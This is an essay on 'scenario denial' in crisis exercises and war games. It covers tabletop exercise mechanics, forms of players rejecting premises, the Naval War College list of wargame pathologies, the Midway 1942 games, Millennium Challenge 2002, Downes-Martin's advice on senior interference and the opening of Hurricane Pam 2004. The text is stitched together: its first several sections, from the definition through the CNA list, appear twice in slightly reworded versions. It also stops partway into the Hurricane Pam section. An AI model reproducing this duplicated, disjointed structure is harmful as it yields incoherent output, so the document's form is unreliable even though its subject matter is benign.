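# Scenario denial: when players reject the premises of crisis exercises

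## What scenario denial is and why exercises are open to it

In a crisis exercise, officials, officers or managers rehearse their response to a hypothetical crisis. Hospitals rehearse for floods, navies for wars, and power companies for attacks on the grid. The organisers write a set of events, and the players act, or talk through how they would act, as though the events were real. Scenario denial, which practitioners often call "fighting the scenario", is when players reject, evade or rewrite those events. It matters because no flood or attack actually takes place, so the organisers can learn only from the players' decisions. A player who does not accept the flood has no reason to decide how to respond to it.

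### How an exercise works

The simplest kind of exercise is the tabletop, in which people sit in a room and talk and no real systems or forces move. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, describes it as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario and says its success depends largely on the group taking part. At the other end are full-scale exercises with ambulances, actors and fake wounds.

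Much American practice follows a doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It was still in use in June 2026, when the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requested public comment on the programme's documentation. FEMA defines a scenario as an outline of the simulated events that drive what players say or do, and says it should be plausible, realistic and challenging. Planners fix some of its details as "ground truth", which has to stay the same throughout the exercise.

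Players receive the scenario in injects, pieces of information or events that arrive as the exercise goes on. At a tabletop, a facilitator usually introduces problems one at a time, perhaps as a written message or a simulated phone call, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. In a larger exercise a control cell, the group of organisers who run the event, works from a timetable of injects. Each entry gives a time, a message, the player who should receive it and the response the organisers expect. The controllers also play everyone who is absent, so the "governor's office" on the telephone may be a colleague in the next room. If players do not give a key response, the controllers can send a contingency inject to give them a second chance. In Ready Scotland's guidance for civil emergencies, *Exercise activity*, control staff likewise adjust injects to what players have just done.

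The control cell must also decide what the players' actions achieve, a task called adjudication. If an admiral in a war game sends ships through a strait, the control cell rules on how many get through, using dice, a computer model or its own judgement. When play ends, the participants discuss the exercise, evaluators compare what happened with what the plans required, and the organisers write an after-action report that lists strengths, weaknesses and corrections.

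Exercises depend on things that everyone present knows to be false. Clocks jump forward six hours, and agencies that would be on the scene are missing. Organisers call these features artificialities and accept them openly. One example is CDPHE's *HF Exercise Plan (EXPLAN)*, a Colorado health department document for a tabletop about a facility that cares for at-risk people. It acknowledges that artificialities will detract from realism and states that planners and participants accept them anyway.

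Game designers use the term "magic circle" for the special place and time that a game creates, in which players accept its limits for the sake of playing. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) takes the term from Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's textbook *Rules of Play* and treats it as much the same thing as the willing suspension of disbelief.

Someone who finds a play's plot silly gives up nothing by sitting through it, but the players in a crisis exercise are often responsible, in their real jobs, for the thing that the scenario breaks. An engineer who accepts that her pumps have failed is conceding that they could, perhaps with her employer listening. Weuve and colleagues note that players often change their behaviour when they think officials from their own service or agency are watching, and that most professional military games therefore forbid attributing remarks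 to individuals.

### Three forms of denial

Suppose a town rehearses its response to a contaminated water supply. The control cell hands out a laboratory report of dangerous bacteria in samples from three districts. The organisers expect the town to tell residents to boil their water.

The manager of the treatment works disputes the inject, arguing that chlorine would have killed the bacteria, so the laboratory must have mixed up its samples. The players spend forty minutes on laboratory practice, and nobody decides whether to warn the residents. Facilitators know this form of denial best because players voice it openly. The consultancy advice in NRI's *Who Needs to be at the Table* includes a stock reply to "this would never happen", which is to ask what the player's role would require if it were happening now.

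The hospital's manager accepts the report without complaint and announces that the hospital will switch to water from tankers. Asked how many tankers will come and whose they are, she answers that the contractor always delivers. She accepts the event but removes its consequences by assuming that a resource will be available. The same contractor may serve two other hospitals in those districts, and the exercise was held partly to find that out. Her denial is harder to catch than the works manager's because she is cooperating. A rule in NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide* partly addresses this: players may use only assets that already exist. NRI warns of a similar problem, which it calls "Superhuman Syndrome", where players suddenly have knowledge or authority that they would lack in a real crisis.

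The mayor's chief of staff took part last year, when the contamination turned out to be sabotage. At ten past nine she rings the police and starts a press statement about an attack, though no inject has mentioned one. She is playing to the script. Exercises that repeat a plot teach players to do this, a habit known as preconditioning. Weuve and colleagues give a real case of playing to cues that exist only in the game. A naval officer on NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy formerly used for training, kept his radars off until he saw the program change from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. The change told him that missiles were on their way, so he switched on his radars and fired. (Playing to win in ways that defeat a game's purpose also goes by the name of gamer mode.)

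In the evaluators' records, the chief of staff may look like the best player. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, when an action comes earlier than the planners anticipated, controllers and evaluators note the time and let play continue. An evaluator comparing her times with the schedule could easily mistake her guess for a quick response.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. If the works manager does not believe the first laboratory, the control cell can send a contingency inject in which a second laboratory confirms the result. That may end the argument, but it also shows everyone at the table which answer the organisers want, and so teaches players to look for a script.

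### The CNA and Naval War College list

The most useful catalogue of what goes wrong comes from war gaming. Around 2003, Robert Rubel, who ran research and analysis in the US Naval War College's war gaming department, wrote a short essay on how the American armed forces misuse war games, naming five broad types of failure. His colleague Stephen Downes-Martin expanded the list, and further discussion brought it to 21 entries. Weuve and colleagues, from the College and from CNA, a research organisation working for it, then started again by dividing a game into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and asking how each could fail. They call these failures "pathologies" and define a pathology narrowly, as the reason a game with achievable objectives does not meet them.

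Five of their entries bear on whether players accept the premises.

Players may distrust the game's data on forces, capabilities and conditions. The suggested remedy is to find out why and earn their trust. Weuve and colleagues quote Peter Perla's point in *The Art of Wargaming* that players who know the range of possible outcomes, and roughly how likely each is, will more readily blame a bad result on the fortunes of war than on a plot by the control team.

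Players may also disbelieve a good model because they cannot see how it works. A model here is the table or program that turns decisions into results. The same opacity can lead controllers who do not know a model's limits to believe it too easily.

Other players feel that they are not in control, because rulings look arbitrary or they lose without knowing why. They begin to act as bored players do, stirring things up or stepping out of their roles and taking others with them. In Rubel's account, the umpire tells a commander what percentage of his force he has lost but, short of time, does not explain the ruling. When the commander asks for more, the umpire tells him to stay out of "the tactical weeds".

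The fourth entry is pushback from players because a game does not fit their preconceptions. In their one sentence on it, Weuve and colleagues say it is often a symptom of poor communication between staff and players.

The last pressure is what Weuve and colleagues call cultural and political risk aversion, in which players will not go against the norms of their branch, service, agency or country. As an example of how deep such loyalties go, they cite the US Air Force's pride in winning control of the air. An officer from that service might resist a scenario in which it loses that control on the first morning. Weuve and colleagues think designers cannot remove this kind of pressure and can only compensate for it.

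The organisers control much of this, since they produce the data, models, explanations and briefings. In the first four entries, refusing to believe the scenario may be a fair response to a badly built game. But a clearer briefing will not do much about institutional loyalty, which players bring into the room and have to live with afterwards.

Weuve and colleagues also borrow Salen and Zimmerman's five types of player. A standard player follows the game's restrictions and has no particular stake in it. A dedicated player does the same with more zeal. An unsportsmanlike player wants badly to win and will break the unwritten rules but not the written ones. A cheater breaks the written rules in secret, and in a way the secrecy acknowledges their authority. A spoil-sport refuses to acknowledge the game and is willing to wreck it for others. People can change type, even within a single game.

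It would be easy to file every scenario denier under spoil-sport, and I think mistaken.

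## What scenario denial is and why exercises are open to it

In a crisis exercise, officials, officers or managers rehearse their response to a disaster that has not happened. Hospitals rehearse floods, navies rehearse wars, and power companies rehearse attacks on the grid. The organisers write a set of events, and the players act, or talk through how they would act, as though the events were real. Scenario denial occurs when players reject, evade or rewrite those events. Practitioners often call it "fighting the scenario". It matters because no flood or attack actually takes place, so the organisers can learn only from what the players decide, and players who do not accept the events have no reason to decide anything.

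### How an exercise works

The simplest kind of exercise is the tabletop, in which people talk in a room and no real systems or forces move. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, describes it in its *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario, and says its success depends largely on the group taking part. The most elaborate kind is the full-scale exercise, with ambulances and actors who play the casualties.

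Much American practice follows a doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It is still in use; the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited public comment in June on the programme's documentation. FEMA defines a scenario as an outline of the simulated events that drive what players say or do, and says it should be plausible, realistic and challenging. Planners fix some of its details as "ground truth", which has to stay the same throughout.

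Players receive the scenario gradually through injects, which are pieces of information or events that arrive as the exercise goes on. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a tabletop facilitator usually introduces problems one at a time, perhaps as a written message or a simulated phone call. In a larger exercise, a control cell, made up of the organisers who run the event, works from a timetable of injects. Each entry gives a time, a message, the player who should receive it and the response the organisers expect. The controllers also play everyone who is absent, so the "governor's office" on the telephone may be a colleague in the next room. If players don't give a key response, the controllers can send a contingency inject to give them a second chance. In Ready Scotland's *Exercise activity*, guidance for civil emergencies, control staff also adjust the injects to what players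 have just done.

Someone must also decide what the players' actions achieve, a step called adjudication. If an admiral in a war game sends ships through a strait, the control cell decides how many get through, using dice, a computer model or its own judgement. When play ends, the participants discuss it, evaluators compare what happened with what the plans required, and the organisers write an after-action report that lists strengths, weaknesses and corrections.

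Crisis exercises depend on things that everyone present knows to be false. The clock may jump forward six hours, or agencies that would be on the scene may be missing. Organisers call these features artificialities and accept them openly. CDPHE's *HF Exercise Plan (EXPLAN)*, a Colorado health department document for a tabletop about a facility that cares for at-risk people, says that planners and participants accept artificialities even though they will detract from realism.

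Game designers call the state of mind this requires the "magic circle". *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) borrows the term from Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's textbook *Rules of Play*. It refers to a special place and time that a game creates, in which players accept the game's limits for the sake of playing. The paper treats it as much the same thing as the willing suspension of disbelief.

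Unlike a theatre audience, players in a crisis exercise can have something to lose by accepting the story, because in their real jobs they are often responsible for the thing the scenario breaks. An engineer who agrees that her pumps have failed has conceded that they could fail, perhaps with her employer listening. Weuve and colleagues note that players often behave differently when officials from their own service or agency are watching or when they know who will read the report, and most professional military games keep remarks anonymous for this reason.

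### Three forms of denial

Suppose a town rehearses its response to a contaminated water supply. The control cell hands out a laboratory report showing dangerous bacteria in samples from three districts. The organisers expect the town to tell residents to boil their water.

The manager of the treatment works disputes the inject, arguing that chlorine would have killed the bacteria, so the laboratory must have mixed up its samples. The players spend forty minutes discussing laboratory practice and never decide whether to warn the residents. Players voice this kind of denial openly, so facilitators can prepare for it. NRI's *Who Needs to be at the Table*, which offers consultancy advice, includes a stock reply to "this would never happen", which is to ask what the player's role would require if it were happening now.

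The hospital's manager accepts the report without complaint and announces that the hospital will switch to water from tankers. Asked how many tankers and whose, she answers that the contractor always delivers. She has accepted the event but removed its consequences by assuming that a resource will be available. The same contractor may serve two other hospitals in those districts, and the exercise was partly meant to reveal this. Her denial is harder to catch than the works manager's because she is cooperating. NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide* partly guards against this by limiting players to assets that already exist. NRI warns of a related problem, "Superhuman Syndrome", where players suddenly have knowledge or authority that they would lack in a real crisis.

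The mayor's chief of staff took part last year, when the contamination turned out to be sabotage. At ten past nine she rings the police and starts a press statement about an attack, though no inject has mentioned one. She is playing to the script. Exercises that repeat a plot teach players to do this, and practitioners call the habit preconditioning. Weuve and colleagues give a real case of playing to cues that exist only in the game. A naval officer on NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy formerly used for training, kept his radars off until he saw the program change from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. The change told him that missiles were on their way, so he switched on his radars and fired. (Playing to win in ways that defeat a game's purpose also has a name, gamer mode.)

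Under the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), when players act earlier than planners anticipated, controllers and evaluators note the time and let play continue. An evaluator working from a timetable could easily mistake the chief of staff's guess for a fast response, so she may look on paper like the best player in the room.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. If the works manager doesn't believe the first laboratory's result, the control cell can send a contingency inject in which a second laboratory confirms it. That may end the argument, but it also shows everyone at the table which answer the organisers want, which teaches players to look for a script.

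### The CNA and Naval War College list

War gamers have catalogued the ways their games fail. Around 2003, Robert Rubel, who ran research and analysis in the war gaming department of the US Naval War College, wrote a short essay on how the American armed forces misuse war games. He named five broad types of failure. His colleague Stephen Downes-Martin expanded the list, and further discussion brought it to 21 entries. Weuve and colleagues, from the College and the research organisation CNA, then started again with a different method. They divided a game into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and asked how each could fail. They call the cause of a failure a "pathology" and define it narrowly, as the reason a game with achievable objectives does not meet them.

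Five of their entries bear on whether players accept the premises.

Players may distrust the data the game supplies on forces, capabilities and conditions. The suggested remedy is to find out why and earn their trust. Perla's earlier book *The Art of Wargaming*, which the report quotes, suggests that players who know the range of possible outcomes, and roughly how likely each is, will more readily blame a bad result on the fortunes of war than on a plot by the control team.

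Players may also disbelieve a model (the table or program that turns decisions into results) because they cannot see how it works, even if the model is good. Controllers may instead believe a model too easily if they do not know its limits.

Other players feel that they are not in control, because rulings look arbitrary or they lose without knowing why. Like bored players, they begin to stir things up, or step out of their roles and take others with them. Rubel describes how this happens when an umpire tells a commander what percentage of his force he has lost but has no time to explain the ruling. When the commander asks for more, the umpire tells him to stay out of "the tactical weeds".

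The source has only one sentence on players who push back because a game does not fit their preconceptions. It says this is often a symptom of poor communication between staff and players.

The remaining entry is cultural and political risk aversion, meaning that players will not go against the norms of their branch, service, agency or country. To show how deep such loyalties go, Weuve and colleagues cite the US Air Force's pride in winning control of the air. An officer from that service might resist a scenario in which it loses that control on the first morning. Weuve and colleagues think designers cannot remove this pressure and can only compensate for it.

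Organisers control most of what leads players to reject a scenario, including the data, models, explanations and briefings. A refusal to believe may be a fair response to a badly built game. But a clearer briefing will not do much about institutional loyalty, because players arrive with it and have to live with it afterwards.

The report also borrows five types of player from Salen and Zimmerman. A standard player keeps to the restrictions and has no particular stake in the game. A dedicated player does the same with more zeal. An unsportsmanlike player badly wants to win and will break the unwritten rules, but not the written ones. A cheater breaks the written rules in secret, which in a way still acknowledges their authority. A spoil-sport refuses to acknowledge the game at all and is willing to wreck it for others. People can move from one type to another within a single game.

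Most scenario deniers are not spoil-sports. Rubel thinks, or at least hopes, that deliberate sabotage is almost non-existent in military games. The works manager in the invented town stays at the table, speaks in his role and believes he is helping. The five types are based on players' attitudes to a game's rules, but he disputes its facts, and a thoroughly dedicated player can do the same.

The list rests on practitioners' experience. Weuve and colleagues describe their early method as remembering games that had failed and extrapolating from them, and they concede that even the later version is "not, strictly speaking, scientific". Because they counted nothing, the list doesn't show how often players distrust the data, or whether opaque models do more harm than institutional loyalty. Its compilers were also game designers, who see denial from the organisers' perspective.

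### When the objection is right

Players who reject a premise are sometimes correct. Rubel's essay describes a large game for war college students in which he used a computer simulation, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to judge moves. The air commanders on the American side kept complaining about the results. After extensive digging, the staff found that the program gave their tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That assumption dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into service, and no later update had corrected it. A controller could have mistaken the complaints for ordinary pushback from airmen unhappy with what air power had achieved. A control cell that overruled them on principle would have kept the error, and Rubel hates to think what decisions might have been based on earlier runs.

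In another large game he describes, the umpires fell behind and failed to remove destroyed enemy units from the shared electronic map, although text messages reported the losses. The commanders noticed the mismatch, but they concluded too much from it and stopped trusting the map altogether.

To tell a sound objection from denial, it helps to ask whether the player is offering evidence about the world or only a reason not to decide. If the works manager points out that the laboratory's own procedure requires a second sample before it reports a positive result, a controller can check that, and if it is true the scenario has a flaw. If he answers instead that nothing like this has happened in thirty years, that is also a fact, but it bears on how likely the event is. The exercise is about what the town would do if the event happened, so his answer serves only to end the discussion.

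Players often combine a reasonable objection with a refusal to decide, so the control cell should not have to choose between giving way and silencing them. It can record the objection for the after-action report, rule that a disputed laboratory result stands for today, and ask for a decision. NYC Emergency Management similarly tells players to accept events as presented, while expecting them to disagree. A player with real evidence loses little by deciding under protest, so one who still refuses once the objection is on record probably had another reason for objecting.

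The question works only if somebody in the control cell knows enough to weigh the answer and is free to act on it. Rank can undermine both conditions, as when senior players or sponsors press for changes during a game. Downes-Martin (2014) argues in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that directors need enough expertise to tell inappropriate interference from justifiable oversight. Players who assume that defences hold, or who follow the script they guess is expected, raise no objection, so the organisers have to ask them. The hospital manager can show the organisers the tanker contract, if there is one, and the chief of staff can name the inject that made her ring the police.

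## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002

Senior officers, as well as players, can reject a scenario's premises. When an umpire rules that a ship has sunk, the loss becomes a premise for the rest of the exercise unless a senior officer overturns it. Officers did so in Japan's war games for Midway in 1942 and in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, and in both cases they had better reasons than the usual accounts suggest.

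### The Japanese games before Midway

Midway is a small atoll about 1,100 miles northwest of Hawaii. In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to attack it to draw out the American aircraft carriers and destroy them. In early May his officers rehearsed the plan in table-top games aboard the battleship Yamato, and his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, presided.

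Most accounts of those games go back to one book, *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which two former naval airmen, Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, published in Japan in 1951. Okumiya, who had been an umpire, recalled that American bombers from the island caught the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away attacking Midway. He threw dice, as the rules required, and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, so Kaga still sank but Akagi was only slightly damaged. Kaga was back in the fleet when the officers rehearsed the later invasions of New Caledonia and Fiji.

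A month later, in the actual battle, the Americans sank Akagi and Kaga, along with Soryu and Hiryu, the other two carriers in the striking force. The games have since become a cautionary tale. In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a US Army staff college monograph, Hanson (2016) applies the CNA and Naval War College list of pathologies to the games and concludes that officials "twice rejected inconvenient outcomes". In his view, a genuine test of the plan appears to have been impossible.

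Popular versions go further. In the Navy League's version, the Japanese officer playing the American side did exactly what Admiral Nimitz, the American commander, would do in June, with much the same results, and an umpire ruled his moves "impossible". Fuchida and Okumiya give a less tidy account, in which someone asked what would happen if American carriers appeared on the flank during the attack on Midway, and the carrier force's staff gave a vague answer.

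Historians now treat the book with caution. Fuchida also claimed that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a decisive strike when the American dive-bombers arrived. Wargamespace's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) describes how Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully checked such claims against sources beyond survivors' memories in *Shattered Sword*. Remembered Sky's *1942*, a history of that year's carrier battles, lists the claim among the most persistent myths of Midway and attributes it to later writers' reliance on Fuchida. None of this disproves the story of the dice, which Okumiya threw himself, although he was also the umpire whom Ugaki overruled.

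It is also unclear how much the ruling mattered. Ugaki was probably right about the bombers. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway hit no Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. Even the three hits he allowed were generous to the island's airmen. Bringing Kaga back for Fiji is defensible too, since the staff wanted to rehearse that operation with the forces they expected to have.

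The ruling did more harm by stopping the players from thinking through the loss of two carriers. If the loss had stood, someone would have had to say what the fleet should do next and whether the plan could survive. Accepting the dice result would not have revealed where the American carriers were, or challenged the Japanese assumption that they would come out only after the attack. Yamamoto, the Navy League notes, refused to consider that the Americans might already know of the attack.

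### Millennium Challenge 2002

Far more records survive from the American exercise. Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, and US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters responsible for developing ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost about $250 million and took more than two years to prepare. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, over 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations, in a single scenario that combined live and computer-simulated forces.

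The command wanted to assess a concept it called Rapid Decisive Operations, the idea that American forces could win in weeks a campaign that would normally take months. They would do this by understanding the enemy better and combining military force with diplomatic, economic and informational pressure. One supporting tool was "operational net assessment", a process for pooling intelligence and predicting how an enemy would react to each American move.

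The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue general controlled much of a Middle Eastern country whose weak government could not restrain him. By war-gaming convention, the American side was Blue and the enemy was Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had brought him in because he was controversial. Before the event, Kernan said publicly that it was "free play" and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win. Kernan had also said, in the official DVIDS news item *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, that he expected some of the things being tested to fail.

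Blue's diplomacy looked to Van Riper like preparation for war, according to his secret report of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Defense Department partly declassified in 2024. Blue sent a formal warning and then a declaration listing demands that he had to meet by 27 July. He tried twice to open talks, without success. When a second group of American landing ships passed through the strait early on the 27th, he decided to strike first.

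He arranged his forces to give American technology few signals to intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights instead of radio. On 26 July he flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react. Then he attacked with missiles from commercial ships and aircraft that kept radio silence. Blue lost nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the newspaper article that made the declassified report widely known.

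Some of the ships described as sunk may only have been disabled. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage for Red, and his table marks many ships as "out of action". After technicians found that the linked computer models had prevented Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles and recalculated the result. Only one more ship survived, the cruiser Antietam.

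The control group ruled that four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The other ships rejoined the game, some as fully operational. Van Riper wrote that the numbers had been worked out backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

### What Red could no longer do

Refloating the fleet was one of many interventions, some of them earlier. From the start, Red could not begin any significant offensive at night because the control group lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. On 29 July, in the third version of these night rules, the controllers let Blue start ground combat at night while Red could only defend.

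On the same day, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to his chief of staff. American paratroops and marines were about to carry out live landings in the western United States, and the simulated battle had to make those landings possible. One order was for Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes", so that Blue could destroy them. If that failed, the controllers would turn the units off.

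Also on 29 July, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue's ground forces invaded the mainland. The director refused, saying it did not match the personality written for Red's general. Van Riper thought it matched exactly. When his chief of staff tried again on 1 August, the control group objected that Blue's response would involve material too highly classified for an exercise held at the "secret" level.

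By August the controllers were writing results in advance. Blue's planners could not gather enough strength to take four disputed islands, so on 5 August the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find Red's general in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location each day until 9 August, when he died in a commando raid they had planned beforehand.

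Van Riper rated how much each of these constraints damaged the assessment. He thought that news coverage slanted towards Blue, for example, had only a minor influence. But he concluded that the result had been "preordained" from at least 31 July and that the event could be presented only as a training exercise. According to Jones, he gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

### The organisers' defence

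Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered these criticisms at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September. Their defence, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is stronger than the popular story of a rigged game suggests.

Kernan did not deny that the fleet had been sunk. He explained that commercial shipping confined the live ships to approved lanes close to the American coast. The simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet sat in plain view of the enemy shore, when the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The simulated ships had also begun to fire on civilian traffic, which the naval model could not handle, and the staff had switched off some of the ships' self-defence systems. The Navy had told him, "We never fight this way," and he thought the objection was fair.

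Kernan's main argument was about time. The command had its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, while the services were also fighting in Afghanistan. If Red had contaminated the landing areas with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone somewhere else. Kernan could do neither, because he had few training areas and about 17 days in total. He said Red was free to think as it liked, but that every exercise has constraints.

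He also thought that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. By Kernan's definition, an exercise measures trained forces against existing doctrine, while an experiment tries out new ideas and has to reach the events that test them. Kernan admitted that the controllers had forced the timing of one late raid. They wanted to see whether Blue's commander could plan quickly using new intelligence, and it did not much matter whether he won.

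### When a reset is legitimate

Hanson, drawing on Perla's *The Art of Wargaming*, argues that umpires may change an outcome to correct a gross error or serve another legitimate objective of the game, but must thoroughly document what they changed and why to preserve the lessons of the original result. He adds that failing to record those lessons often does more damage than the intervention.

Refloating the fleet had a legitimate purpose, because thousands of troops were waiting to train and their landings made no sense without the ships that supported them. There was also a fair case for correcting errors, since the models had put the ships in the wrong place with their defences partly off.

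The control group also recorded at least the loss of the fleet, which Kernan acknowledged publicly a month after the event. Cash told the reporters that "we document everything" and described one lesson specifically. He said he had known the attack was coming because he could see both sides. Blue's staff had not known, even though operational net assessment was supposed to warn them, while Blue's commander had sensed trouble from talking with other commanders. This lesson does not depend on where the ships were. By Van Riper's account, Blue's own intelligence summary of 15 July had assessed Red's flights as consistent with training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on an important American ship.

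The command acted on some of what it learned. Kernan said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and he held back operational net assessment and the effects-based approach to combining national power. His decision does not fit well with Van Riper's later claim that the whole event was a sham to prove the concepts.

The rest of the record is weaker. The official report ran to 752 pages, and Jones notes that it rated the loss of a carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". It did concede that the limits on Red had tightened until the end state was scripted, and that the scripting ensured Blue's victory. But the report became public only in 2012. Van Riper's detailed criticism stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after Jones had asked for its release. Kernan, who said Van Riper had classified it himself, had told reporters in 2002 that much of it could probably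 be released. A frank public argument about the exercise could have helped officers planning the invasion of Iraq in the winter of 2002.

More seriously, nobody repeated the test. The obvious remedy was to move the misplaced ships out to sea, switch their defences back on and let Red attack again. The result would have helped show whether the fleet was sunk because of faults in the models or in the concept being tested. Kernan himself said that an advantage of simulation is that one can stop, reset and run it again until one has the data. Instead the controllers restored the fleet and restricted Red at the same time, so the later fighting could not show which explanation was right.

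The decision to refloat met, or nearly met, the standard, but the two weeks that followed did not. A reset returns players to an earlier position and lets them play on. After 29 July, the director instead chose the results, and documenting those choices does not make them a test.

The refusals of chemical weapons were also poorly explained. Kernan's reason, the 36 hours of aircraft, was an ordinary artificiality, but Van Riper was told that his character would not use chemical weapons, and later that the classification was wrong. A controller who presents a scheduling problem as a fact about the enemy makes the scenario less believable and gives the player good cause to dispute it. Kernan answered that Van Riper did not know the timetable because he had wanted no extra information. The control group could still have told him that the landing zones were off limits for those hours.

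### Downes-Martin on interference

In his talk *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), Downes-Martin tries to explain why such things keep happening in games whose directors know better. He compares three groups of senior people to the witches in *Macbeth*: the director's own superiors, the senior officers who lead teams of players, and the sponsor who commissioned the game. A game needs all three groups, but any of them can ruin it.

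He gives two reasons not to let them redesign a game. First, people who have spent years managing lose whatever specialist knowledge they once had, and past success makes them overconfident about events they do not control. Second, they have a stake in the answer. He cites three conditions that the physicist David Goodstein identified in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they knew what the answer would be, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce a single experiment precisely. War games meet all three conditions. He takes this as a reason for a director to plan for the risk, not as proof of bad faith.

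A game director's superiors second-guess his or her decisions and, together with the sponsor, may demand changes during play, when there is no time to work out what the changes will break. Senior players start wanting to redesign the game as soon as they arrive. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer try to do this during play. Because the director did not confront him, he seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored the game. Sponsors may want support for an answer they already have, or they may leave the work to a junior officer and overrule him at a late stage.

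Most of Downes-Martin's remedies come before play begins. The director should interview the sponsor in person for about an hour, asking what he wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't already have it and when he is due to leave his post. The director then writes up the answers in a few pages for the sponsor to correct or sign. When Downes-Martin met one sponsor, the man flatly contradicted what his own staff had said about his top objective.

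The director should "recruit, not invite" the senior players. He explains the objectives and design to each candidate early, while he can still take in good suggestions, and asks for a commitment to play the game as designed. If a candidate refuses, the director finds someone else. If a senior player breaks the agreement, the director gives a polite reminder. If that fails, he stops the game and calls in the sponsor and his own superiors.

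Half the members of a working group of professional war gamers studied how well-meant games succeed, and the other half studied how somebody would design a game to deceive. Its report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), recommends that Blue be able to lose and that an independent board review everything from the objectives to the adjudication. It also recommends that sponsors and key stakeholders neither play Blue nor adjudicate, but play Red, where they have to look for the holes in their own ideas.

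Both games broke the rule about adjudication. In the Midway game, Ugaki belonged to the staff whose plan was being tested. At Millennium Challenge, Cash's directorate had developed the concepts and his office had designed the experiment that tested them. By Van Riper's account, the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor, a retired officer in a role like his own, set the main conditions of the battle after 29 July. On 3 August, Blue's mentor took control of the location of Red's chemical weapons.

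These remedies rest on the judgement of experienced practitioners, and nobody has compared games that follow them with games that do not. Downes-Martin also acknowledges that if the director's own superiors order a change, the director makes it, after warning them of the likely damage and telling them that the report will record who asked for it. The threat of being named works on superiors who care what readers will think, but it would have had less effect at Joint Forces Command, which owned the concepts, ran the game and wrote the report.

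Recruiting Van Riper on clear terms might have done more good. To Kernan, he looked like a senior player who would not play the game as designed. Van Riper had read the directive and the control plan, found that their stated purpose was to assess the concepts, and attacked accordingly. An hour's conversation in the spring could have settled which days were reserved for the live landings and what Red was allowed to do on the others. Instead, Van Riper had Kernan's public promise of "free play", a phrase Kernan told reporters in September he wished he had not used.

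## Hurricane Pam 2004

Hurricane Pam was a July 2004 planning exercise for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. Its designers settled the results before the players arrived, to try to prevent arguments like those in the Midway and Millennium Challenge war games, where officers overruled results after the dice or the computer had produced them. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, and the designers could compare their premises with a real disaster.

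More than 300 officials from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies and 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) met in Baton Rouge for the first workshop. FEMA paid for it and hired IEM, a local emergency management company, to build the scenario in 53 days. Sean Fontenot, the state's chief emergency planner at the time, told the US Senate in written evidence that such work normally takes six months to a year (*Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006).

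Planners usually write a plan and then hold an exercise to test it. For Hurricane Pam, the money had to be spent by the end of September 2004 and the worst of the hurricane season began in August, so the organisers reversed the order. Players would respond to a disaster scenario, and their decisions would become the plan. Fontenot disagreed with the idea at first but came to support it because the people who would run the response would write the plan. Since there was no plan to test, the organisers did not formally evaluate the exercise.

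### How the designers settled the consequences

Fontenot asked the National Weather Service for a slow-moving Category 3 storm that would push water over the levees. He wanted to show that a catastrophe did not require a Category 4 or 5. The forecasters based the storm on Hurricane Georges, which had turned away from New Orleans in 1998, but had it hit the city. IEM added 20 inches of rain, and the flood depths came from a government storm surge model.

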